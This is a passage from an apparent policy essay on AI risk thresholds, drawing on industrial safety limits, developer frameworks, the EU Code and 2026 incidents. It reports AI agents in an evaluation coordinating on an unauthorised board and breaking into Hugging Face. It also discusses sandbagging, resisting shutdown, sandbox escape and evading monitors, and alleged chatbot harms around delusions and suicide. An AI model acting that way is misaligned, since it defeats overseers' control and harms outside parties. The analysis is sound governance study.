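But a share of national income would be a poor threshold for deciding whether to release a model. The Barbadian equivalent of the American trigger is about $230,000, roughly the price of a house, and any capable model could help somebody do that much damage. Because a developer sells the same model everywhere, the country with the smallest economy would in effect set the limit for all the others. Proportional thresholds make more sense for decisions that each country makes for itself, such as which incidents companies must report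 to its government or how much to spend on backup systems. They are also easier to defend for financial losses than for deaths. A rule that treated 50 deaths as less serious in Texas than in Barbados because Texas has more people would be hard to justify to the victims' families.

### Sixty deaths in a day, or one a day for a year

The state laws count only the harm from a single incident. Suppose an AI agent acting without human supervision attacks a hospital network and shuts down equipment, and 60 patients die that night. The incident counts as catastrophic because more than 50 people died. Now suppose the same agent interferes with equipment in one hospital after another and kills one patient a day. After a year 365 people are dead, about six times as many, but no attack has killed more than one person, so none meets the threshold.

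A court might treat the whole campaign as one incident, since one agent carried it out. That argument would be harder to make about a medical chatbot whose dosing errors killed unrelated people in different towns. Even if it succeeded, the deaths might not match any of the events that the laws list.

The best defence of the clause is the developers' argument that people have time to stop a slow harm, but they can stop it only if somebody notices it. More than 8,000 people die in the United States on an average day, so one extra death a day, each in a different hospital, could easily go unexplained for a year.

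A limit on total deaths would have the opposite fault, because it would catch almost any product with enough users. If a billion people use a chatbot and it kills 365 of them in a year, the risk to each user is about 1 in 2.7 million. HSE regards a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable for an individual, so the risk to each user can look trivial even when the total number of deaths looks like a disaster.

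### How often may a chemical plant kill fifty people?

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set separate limits for individual and group risk long before frontier AI. Under the individual limit, a member of the public should not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from an activity that others impose for society's benefit. Because a risk can be low for each person and still be unacceptable in total, HSE added a limit for disasters. It considers the risk intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

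That figure came from a political decision. In the 1970s the government studied the refineries and gas stores on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, and Parliament discussed the results. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE turned that judgment into a general limit.

The Dutch limit was much stricter. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) compares European practice and reports that, under the Dutch rules of 2004, accidents with more than 10 deaths should be no likelier than 1 in 100,000 a year, and those with more than 100 deaths no likelier than 1 in 10 million. Both limits equal 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths. For 50 deaths, this formula gives 0.001 ÷ 2,500, or 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British limit.

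HSE published only the figure for 50 deaths. Its later guidance for inspectors of chemical sites extended the limit to accidents of other sizes by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. Under the Dutch formula, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer, so the two limits move further apart as accidents get bigger.

| Deaths in one accident | Britain, extended from HSE's figure | Netherlands, former guide value |
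|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The difference was smaller in practice than the comparison suggests, because neither figure was a strict legal limit. HSE called its criteria guidelines and said that this one applied directly only to major industrial sites, not to a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Its inspectors did not enforce improvements because of group risk alone. The Dutch figure was a guide value that local authorities had some freedom to depart from, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a Dutch network of safety specialists. The strict Dutch limit was on individual risk, and it barred homes where a person's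 yearly risk of death was above one in a million.

In 2024 the Netherlands replaced the group calculation with maps of the areas that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach, partly because officials and residents had found the old curves hard to relate to. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet for the fire services, explains that authorities no longer have to draw the curve but must still take account of the chance that ten or more people will die.

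### Why one large accident might be worse than many small ones

A hundred accidents that kill ten people each cause as many deaths as one accident that kills a thousand. On the British line the hundred accidents together count the same as the single one, but on the steeper Dutch line the single accident counts a hundred times as much.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency offers two practical reasons for giving large accidents extra weight. A large accident can overwhelm ambulances and hospitals, so that people die who would have survived a smaller one. It can also strike a single neighbourhood so hard that the community doesn't recover. Both reasons are sound, but the agency admits that neither explains why the rule should use the square of the deaths instead of some other power. It suggests that accidents with up to about five deaths need no extra weight, and that those above 500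 or 1,000 might deserve even more than the Dutch gave them.

Others doubt that large accidents should get extra weight. HSE noted in its guidance that recent research had questioned the idea, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. The Dutch government gave extra weight to large accidents involving chlorine, but Jongejan points out that its cost-benefit studies of flood defences in the same years counted each death equally, however many people drowned together.

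This choice matters far more for AI than for chemical plants because the feared disasters are much larger. Extending both lines to 2,000 deaths, the low end of OpenAI's "thousands", would give a British limit of 1 in 200,000 a year and a Dutch limit of 1 in 4 billion. For an epidemic that killed a million people, the limits would be 1 in 100 million and 1 in a quadrillion. No developer could show that its model met the last figure, so the Dutch formula amounts to a ban at this scale. HSE would rightly object to stretching its criterion this far, but the exercise shows how a seemingly small choice about how much weight to give large accidents can turn a tolerable risk into a prohibited one.

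The AI texts specify how bad a harm must be but, unlike these industrial rules, hardly ever how likely. California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" without giving odds. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. By contrast, under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

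Better estimates of AI risk would make such limits easier to use, but probably wouldn't produce agreement on what they should be. Ale (2014), in *Better science does not make decisions easier*, reviewed forty years of progress in estimating industrial risks and found that the basic disputes about acceptability remained.

### More dangerous than what?

A limit that applies to each plant separately has a loophole. Suppose a Dutch plant had a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people, which is above the guide value. If the owner split it into two companies with half the risk each, both would meet the guide value, but the neighbours would be no safer. Jongejan describes this problem for chemical sites, and AI developers face a similar one each time they release a new model.

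A developer can measure a model's absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm once the model is available, including the danger that already existed. Marginal risk is only what the model adds. Most developers prefer to measure marginal risk, with good reason. If ten other models can already explain how to make a nerve agent, withholding an eleventh protects nobody and deprives its users of everything else it can do.

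A limit on added risk lets risk build up when the baseline includes other recent models. Suppose terrorists have a 1% chance each year of carrying out a biological attack without help from AI, and developers may release any model that adds less than 0.1 percentage points. If twenty models come out one after another and each adds 0.09 points to the risk left by its predecessors, they all pass, but the yearly chance of an attack rises to 2.8%. If the increase were measured from the original 1%, the second model would fail, because the first two together add 0.18 points.

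The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that one careless company can shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a dangerous model. For the same reason, the Berkeley researchers warned against comparing new models only with those already on the market.

The alternative is to fix the baseline at some date. According to the Forum's June 2025 survey, Anthropic used the world of 2023 as the baseline for its initial assessments. A fixed baseline prevents creep, but the Forum lists several drawbacks: it could hold back careful developers while careless ones carry on, companies may be unable to keep to it without a common standard, and the danger from terrorists can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

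In practice, companies mix fixed and moving baselines. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses a fixed baseline, the tools that existed before frontier AI. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. Google's policy also lets its measures depend on what others do. Meta, by contrast, uses a moving baseline to judge whether a model is dangerous, asking whether it makes possible something that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not.

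California's exemption for information already available from sources other than AI models is a compromise. Under it, information in a textbook raises the baseline, but answers from a rival's chatbot don't. This blocks the most obvious route for risk creep, though it may no longer do so once someone posts the chatbot's answers on an ordinary website.

A developer deciding on a single release needs to know the marginal risk, because that is all its decision can change. But somebody also has to watch the total risk, and a rule applied to each model separately cannot limit that. Jongejan shows this with lorries carrying dangerous goods. On one road, each of 25 kilometres just meets the risk limit. On another, one kilometre exceeds it fivefold and the other 24 are very safe. Inspectors who check each kilometre will approve the first road and reject the second, although the second is safer overall.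 He would start with a limit for the whole country and divide it among the routes. Governments could in theory do the same with AI by giving each developer a share of a national risk limit. They would need much better risk estimates first, and every company would argue for a bigger share.

### Whether benefits can make up for it

The Berkeley researchers hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, which follows from HSE's definition of its top band. Critics don't usually dispute the logic, but they doubt that anyone should put a risk in such a band without first looking at the benefits.

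Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 survey on risk, made the case for weighing benefits in *Acceptable Risk* (1994), a proposal for American regulators. Fischhoff argues that people choose between courses of action rather than judging risks in isolation, and will accept a more dangerous option if it offers enough in return. Someone who drives home at night accepts the risk to get home, without deciding that the same chance of dying is fine in general. Fischhoff thinks no reasonable society would want the same limit on risk for every technology, regardless of its benefits.

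Suppose a model speeds up medical research and saves 10,000 lives a year, but also creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an epidemic that would kill 10 million people. The epidemic would kill an average of 100 people a year, so a simple comparison favours release by a hundred to one. The British line, if it extended this far, would allow such an epidemic a chance of only one in a billion a year, and the model's risk is 10,000 times higher. Refusing to weigh the benefits would mean giving up the 10,000 lives saved each year, and calling the risk intolerable by definition is not enough to justify that.

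Fischhoff, however, would require a technology's benefits to outweigh its risks for every member of society, not just in total lives. A patient whose disease the model helps to cure comes out ahead, but a healthy farmer who will never be able to afford the new drugs faces the same epidemic and gains nothing, so the model fails. Fischhoff allows compensation, which can include a reduction in other risks, so the model might still pass if its developer paid for vaccines and disease monitoring where the farmer lives. Since nobody can interview everyone affected, he would settle for evidence of the trade-offs that most people would accept.

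Probably no frontier model would pass this test if it were applied literally. But the test shows the flaw in the simple comparison, which lets some people's gains offset other people's deaths.

Another reason to keep benefits out of decisions about particular models is that the company seeking to release a model usually supplies the estimates of both its risks and its benefits, and it earns money if the benefits are judged to outweigh the risks. Koessler and colleagues list protection against motivated reasoning as one advantage of setting a limit in advance. They still consider benefits relevant to setting the limit, which requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should matter, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

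Judging by Canvey Island, the two sides may be closer than they appear. HSE now rules out a plant whose risk exceeds its limit, whatever the plant produces. But the ministers who found the risk on Canvey Island just tolerable knew that the site supplied fuel and jobs, and might have judged it differently if it had made something less useful. They considered the benefits once, in public, and the regulator then stopped reconsidering them for each new applicant. HSE did allow for "exceptional reasons" to continue an activity above the limit, and an AI developer with a promising cancer drug would claim to have one.

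## Whether a list can be complete

A limit on harm protects people only from the harms it lists, and hardly any list is presented as complete. Raman and colleagues call their eight categories non-exhaustive. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google promises to keep looking for other areas of severe risk, and METR found that all twelve company policies it compared explain how the company will update them. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet thought of.

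### Why lists have gaps

Some risks are missing from a list because the capability behind them is new. OpenAI's first framework had no category for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test. A model can do this reliably only if it can tell a test from ordinary use, and early chatbots mostly couldn't. OpenAI added sandbagging to its research categories in April 2025.

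Other risks drop off the list because nobody can measure them well enough. Until the same revision, OpenAI tracked a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. It then moved this ability to its research categories. It said its scenarios for the risk were not mature enough for the scrutiny a tracked category gets, but did not claim that the danger had shrunk.

A risk can also come from a combination of capabilities that no single category describes. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might escape its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test it, or evade the software that monitors it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track the other risks on the list.

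Slow harms are easy to miss because there is no single event to investigate. Raman and colleagues mention workplace automation. Suppose law firms stop recruiting trainees because a model can do their work. Nobody loses a job, and the firms save money every year. Twenty years later, few experienced lawyers remain to notice the model's mistakes, but no one could have filed an incident report at any point.

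Values also change, and those changes can shorten a list as well as lengthen it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military applications of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The bans were in usage policies, and the appeal of defence contracts may explain why the developers came to seek military uses just as well as a change in values does.

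The MIT AI Risk Repository suggests how much individual lists leave out. For its first version, in August 2024, researchers collected the risks in 43 published frameworks and sorted them into 23 kinds. The average framework mentioned 34% of the 23, the most comprehensive mentioned about 70%, and none mentioned them all. Some of these gaps are deliberate, since a paper on chatbot ethics need not cover nuclear weapons. Combining the frameworks doesn't make a complete list either, because it can't add risks that nobody had written about. The researchers later added a 24th kind, risks from interactions between AI systems.

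### How the EU Code looks for further risks

The EU's Code of Practice has four compulsory risks and a procedure for finding others. Under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's text, a developer has to:

1. Compile a list of risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code supplies examples as varied as major accidents, public mental health and non-human welfare. The developer must also consider outside research, what it knows about similar models, reports of serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
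2. Examine the nature and source of each risk. A systemic risk must have the three essential features in the AI Act's definition, including being specific to the most advanced capabilities. Six further features count in favour without being essential, including speed, irreversibility and a tendency to grow with the number of users.
3. Decide which of the risks are systemic, and add the four compulsory ones.

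The developer must then assess every risk on the resulting list and complete the whole process before putting a model on the market. It must also review its framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks have become unacceptable.

The Code doesn't specify how much evidence a developer needs to add a new risk. Its introduction invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, so a developer may add a risk before researchers agree about it. But the developer can also cite the same uncertainty to conclude that the risk isn't systemic. The developer makes the initial decision, though it has to take into account any information the AI Office sends.

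Changing the four compulsory risk categories requires revising the Code. The experts who led its drafting asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

### Research categories and exploratory levels

OpenAI and Google also have places for risks that they take seriously but don't yet fully understand.

OpenAI uses its research categories for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and for capabilities, such as sandbagging, that may do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. It promises to develop scenarios and tests for both kinds, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

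A research category can affect decisions before OpenAI makes it a tracked category. If a model appears to be sandbagging, for example, OpenAI may have to find a test that overcomes this, or assume that the model is as capable as it could plausibly be. The suggested response to self-copying is to make it a tracked category, but OpenAI might then write the thresholds after a model has already acquired the ability.

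The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the research and decides whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise but have no formal power to propose a category. OpenAI also wrote a separate framework to meet its legal obligations, and everyone it names as able to propose updates to that framework works for the company.

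Google marks a level as exploratory when the research behind it is at an early stage. The definition may change substantially, but a model that reaches the level still needs safeguards and a safety case before release. In 2026 Google also introduced "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind published four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026, which gave it three opportunities to revise the categories.

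| List | Who decides on a new category | What the category needs | When the list comes up for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, further risks | The developer | Three essential features, with no fixed amount of evidence | Before a model goes on the market, and at least once a year |
| EU Code, compulsory risks | The Commission, by revising the Code | No standard in the final Code | Every two years, if the Commission follows the drafters' advice |
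| OpenAI, tracked categories | Company leaders, with board oversight | All five published criteria | Periodically, or after significant new information |
| OpenAI, research categories | Company leaders, with board oversight | The potential to cause or contribute to severe harm | Periodically |
| Google | Internal governance bodies | A foreseeable path to significant or severe harm | At least once a year |

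These procedures depend on someone first noticing a new risk. Raman and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack or explore a model without a fixed script. In a scripted test, testers might ask a model a hundred questions about viruses and count the useful answers. In an open-ended one, they might give it a broad goal, internet access and a week, and watch what it does.

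The EU Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but only when a developer is analysing a systemic risk it has already identified. A team exploring cyberattacks may discover that the model manipulates its users, but nobody has to run a test with no category in mind. Such a test would also miss most slow harms, which may appear only after millions of people have used the model for months. The Code's monitoring after release, which can draw on user complaints, anonymous reports and outside research, is more likely to find them.

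### Persuasion on and off the list

Persuasion is a useful test of these procedures because companies and regulators had much the same evidence about it and reached different decisions.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its first framework. It defined the most dangerous level as a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

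By contrast, the EU Code made harmful manipulation a compulsory category in July 2025, and Google DeepMind added it to its list in September. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google had developed new tests for it, some with human participants. Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework it announced that December did not mention manipulation. By July 2026 Anthropic was describing the framework as covering it, but the company's Responsible Scaling Policy still had no threshold for it. OpenAI restored the subject in May 2026, but only in its own compliance framework, so OpenAI and Anthropic each have one list that includes manipulation and another that doesn't.

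The different criteria explain much of this. Suppose a government uses a model to hold private conversations with millions of foreign voters before an election. The capability could plausibly lead to the harm, and personal conversations on that scale are arguably new. Researchers can measure how far a model changes people's minds in an experiment, though this is a poor guide to an election result. On these points, persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria reasonably well.

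Persuasion fits the severity criterion less well, because OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A stolen election would not count unless it led to something like a war. Persuasion may also fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because people usually change their minds gradually and can change them back. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not discuss them one by one.

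The EU Code counts damage to democratic processes as harm, even without a link to deaths or financial losses. Speed strengthens the case for listing a risk but isn't a requirement.

Google accepts some of the points that probably counted against persuasion at OpenAI. It expects the harm to come relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It uses these points to argue against very costly security measures, but it keeps manipulation on its list and recommends the same security level for it as for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

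OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion is harder to defend for the research categories, which don't have to meet the five criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He also reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category. OpenAI's own text supports that recommendation, because its research category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. A model that talked an engineer into revealing a password would be using persuasion to carry out a cyberattack.

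OpenAI's preference for society-wide solutions is a good reason not to rely on pre-release testing, but a weak reason to leave persuasion out of the company's research programme on severe risks. Some testing is evidently possible, since Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed persuasion and manipulation as one of five risk dimensions in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

OpenAI's compliance framework defines manipulation more narrowly than the EU Code does. The Code covers distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and targeting powerful individuals as well as whole populations. OpenAI's definition refers to behaviour and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The Code also requires measurable levels for every compulsory risk, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's published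 text has no such levels for manipulation, but it is a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two sets of events in 2026 tested the lists more severely. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

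Nearly every developer lists cyberattacks, but some of these categories don't fit an attack that no person ordered. Google's cyber level, for instance, is about people misusing a model, so such an attack fits better under its level for stealth and situational awareness. That level covers models that can understand their circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that they might seriously undermine human control. Google applies it to risky uses inside the company as well as to public releases.

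OpenAI had anticipated the problem most clearly in its framework. More than a year earlier, the company had warned that a model with both hacking skill and autonomy could get past its sandbox. Once a model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, the framework also required safeguards against the model itself, as well as malicious users, before large-scale internal use. The break-in happened anyway, so the main failure was in OpenAI's safeguards. A longer list would not have prevented it, though a category for groups of agents might have led OpenAI to test how they behaved together.

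A few weeks later, the same category worked more as OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, after several days of tests, and could react so quickly because it had decided in advance which results would matter.

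### The lawsuits over delusions and suicide

On 14 October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it, while OpenAI presented the chatbot as safe. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The Future of Life Institute reports that families have also brought wrongful-death claims against Google.

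The manipulation categories look like the closest match for a chatbot that agrees with a lonely user's delusions night after night, but they were written mostly with propaganda in mind. Google's level requires somebody to misuse the model, OpenAI's examples are coordinated campaigns, and the EU Code refers to the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. The chatbot's agreement need not be part of anyone's strategy.

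The outer tier of the EU Code comes closer, because public mental health is among the examples a developer must consider. A developer might reason that a widely used chatbot can affect public health throughout the EU, and that the danger grows with the number of users. It would then have to decide whether the danger is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The developer could argue that it isn't, since people were already confiding in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, in the 1960s. A critic could answer that ELIZA could not remember someone's fears for months and discuss them convincingly at any hour. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Code lets the developer make the initial choice between them. OpenAI's published compliance framework has no entry for mental health.

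China's TC260 came closest to naming the problem. Its 2025 framework listed emotional dependence on AI a year before the eight states sued, but it did not define how much dependence was too much.

| List | Break-in at Hugging Face | Delusions and suicide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered, as a cyber risk combined with autonomy | Not covered |
| Google's framework | Partly covered, by the stealth level | Not covered unless a person misuses the model |
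| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Partly covered, as sabotage by a misaligned model | Not covered |
| EU Code | Covered by two compulsory risks | Covered if the developer finds the risk systemic |
| California's SB 53 | Category fits, but the reported harm is far below the threshold | Not covered |
| TC260's 2025 framework | Loss of control listed, without a limit | Emotional dependence listed, without a limit |

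Both dangers were already known. OpenAI had described a scenario much like the break-in, and in the same document it said it was studying how its models affected people's emotional well-being, a problem it had assigned to other policies. A search for entirely new risks would have done little to help in either case.

Listing mental health might not have prevented the alleged harm either, because a short test before release could easily miss a problem that develops over months of conversation. But listing it would have required the developer to set a standard for acceptable harm and keep checking against it, for example by looking for signs of crisis in long conversations.

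### The case for closing the list

A closed list covers only the risks it names and changes only by formal amendment. The best argument for one is legal certainty. If a regulator can fine a company for failing to manage a risk, the company should be able to find out beforehand which risks count. Criminal codes list offences for a similar reason. A broad phrase such as "society as a whole" could include almost anything, and a cautious developer might spend more on legal advice than on testing.

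Closing the list also limits governments. A regulator with an open-ended power to add harms could add political dissent, as China's rules on generated content already do. A legislature can add dissent to a closed list too, but only by amending a text that people can read.

Another argument for keeping the list stable is that a biosecurity team can then spend years improving one set of tests. Frequent additions would pull specialists and money towards whichever risks had recently been in the news, and developers would have less chance to learn from repeated testing.

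Finally, fixed categories make companies easier to compare. If one developer reports on "manipulation", another on "influence operations" and a third on "emotional reliance", readers can't tell which model is safest. The Future of Life Institute likewise keeps most of the measures in its index the same so that it can follow each company over time. Of the 37 measures in its July 2026 edition, 35 came from the previous one. The two additions cover military use and how companies respond to major incidents.

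A closed list encourages developers to look only for the dangers it names. A company that discovered another danger would have a new problem but no legal duty to solve it. Legislatures are usually slow to amend laws, although the EU's quick ban on nudifier apps shows that they can act fast when a harm is visible and almost nobody defends it.

### A fixed core with an open outer tier

The EU Code is meant to combine the advantages of a fixed list and an open-ended search. Its list of risks that developers must assess gives them certainty and allows comparisons, and its search procedure covers risks that the drafters left out. OpenAI's split between tracked and research categories is broadly similar.

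This is probably the best structure available, and the core worked reasonably well in 2026. The break-in fell within existing categories, and OpenAI had decided in advance what Astra's test results would mean. The outer tier worked less well, because the Code required developers to consider public mental health but let them decide that it didn't qualify. Such decisions often fall to the developer with the most to lose from listing the risk.

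It is also too easy to take a risk off the list. OpenAI dropped persuasion in a single revision and explained the decision in one paragraph, without making persuasion a research category. A better rule would let developers move a risk from the core to the outer tier, but not remove it from the list directly. They would have to say which criterion the risk no longer met and what evidence would bring it back. If OpenAI had followed such a rule in 2025, critics could have checked the evidence against each criterion instead of guessing which one had been decisive.

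Additions to the list need a similar trigger. Several credible reports of the same serious harm could oblige a developer to assess that harm formally and to publish its reasons if it still left the harm off its list. Because the reports would only start an investigation, they would not have to prove that the model was responsible. Many wrongful-death suits over mental-health harms would meet that test long before a court reached a verdict. The developer might then decide that better monitoring was enough and keep the model on the market, but it would have to give a reason for leaving mental health off its list.

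## Who should decide

A duty to give reasons only helps if somebody can reject them. Most companies that publish a list of intolerable risks choose the categories themselves, and nobody outside the company can overrule that choice. The law usually lets them set many of the thresholds too. Developers, governments, experts and the public all have some claim to make these decisions, and each has already made some.

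### Developers know the models

Developers understand their models before anyone else does, and they can act on a finding at once. OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical capabilities and announced this the next day, whereas a legislature might have taken months to agree on a definition. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

A company that sets its own limits may loosen them as it gets close to them. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, meant to protect the weights of its more dangerous models from theft, originally made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic recorded the change publicly and called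 it minor. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic was deciding how strict a standard it had to meet.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether a risk is worth taking. It now publishes Risk Reports explaining whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify the risks. This approach lets benefits justify even a risk in the top band of HSE's scheme, which HSE does not allow. People who would share the risk without sharing the benefits have no part in the judgement.

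Anthropic doesn't claim that this arrangement is ideal. It thinks third parties should probably govern all the relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that in the meantime, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work under voluntary schemes.

### The promise to consult outsiders

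Companies have been uneven in keeping their Seoul promise to take outside input on thresholds. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept it, because the text doesn't specify how much input is enough. Z.ai had no published framework by June 2026, so it had no public thresholds to comment on. OpenAI lets outside experts advise on its categories but gives them no formal power to propose one.

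Outsiders have changed the wording of at least one threshold, though not through a formal consultation. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities, which is a more demanding test because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. When the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, it cited the need to track the threat better in its public log but named no outside adviser.

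Outsiders' formal input is mostly on the results of a company's risk assessments. Anthropic, for example, plans to have independent experts review its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Reviewers can check whether Anthropic has assessed its models honestly, but only after the company has chosen its risk limits.

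### When a competitor accepts more risk

Some frameworks also let a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, after a rival releases a less protected model, and Google's policy has a similar clause. Both clauses leave the definition of dangerous capabilities unchanged but let the company accept more of the risk that remains after safeguards. The Seoul promise was about this remaining risk.

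Anthropic's policy starts with what the company will do on its own. In an appendix, Anthropic also commits to trying to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. GovAI notes that Anthropic used to present some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the beginning.

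The critic is right that this is a different kind of promise. Anthropic feared a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on. By Anthropic's own account, this had not yet happened when it gave up the stronger promise. It has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

If every developer had OpenAI's clause, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry, though OpenAI's conditions would limit the damage. With Anthropic's clause, developers might all wait for somebody else to go first. Either way, the least careful company influences how much risk the others accept, and so how much everyone else faces.

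### Governments can bind every company

A law largely solves this problem within one country, because it applies to a company's competitors too. Governments also have a better claim to decide on the public's behalf, at least where voters can remove them. New York's legislators used that authority when they lowered the RAISE Act's casualty threshold to match California's. Aligning the two laws was a reasonable aim, but it had little to do with how many deaths New Yorkers would tolerate.

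Governments tend to exempt themselves from limits on AI. The EU AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its bans don't cover some of the most dangerous uses. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a December 2025 meeting expected the same problem with red lines on loss of control. They thought governments and companies would cite national security and the race with China to argue that superficial human oversight was enough.

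A government also answers only to its own citizens. American voters can punish a president who tolerates too much risk from a model made in California, but Kenyans who face the same risk cannot.

### Experts prefer a panel

Specialists can compare evidence from several companies and countries, and they don't need to win elections or sell models. The December meeting, part of the Athens Roundtable (held that year in London), brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. They came from government, industry, civil society and universities, and included staff of frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes. The organisers asked them to name risks that nobody should ever permit, and grouped the answers into seven areas:

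- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- CBRN weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI in autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

This list is broader than most developers' lists. One proposed red line would forbid AI systems from encouraging suicide or self-harm, which the state attorneys general accuse ChatGPT of doing. But The Future Society, which had helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, describes the proposals as ideas with notable support, not a consensus. A different organiser might have invited different experts and got a different list.

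The group also suggested that regulators hold companies to the limits in the companies' own frameworks. Regulators could do this quickly, but companies would still choose the limits, and they might promise less once breaking a promise could lead to a fine.

Two surveys have also asked experts about thresholds. One of them, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), received answers from 76 of the 303 specialists it invited. They rated 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, CBRN and other public safety risks, and discrimination. One measure was a set of red lines that a regulator or standards body would define, with an immediate halt if a model crossed one. Depending on the kind of risk, between 51% and 78% agreed that this measure would effectively reduce it.

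The survey did not ask who should set the thresholds, and nobody rated the same red lines with a company in charge, so this result does not show that respondents preferred third-party thresholds. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that each measure was required by law, properly carried out by companies and overseen by a capable regulator, which removes many of the usual objections to regulation. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry. Incident reporting had more support than red lines, with 70% to 91% agreeing that it would work.

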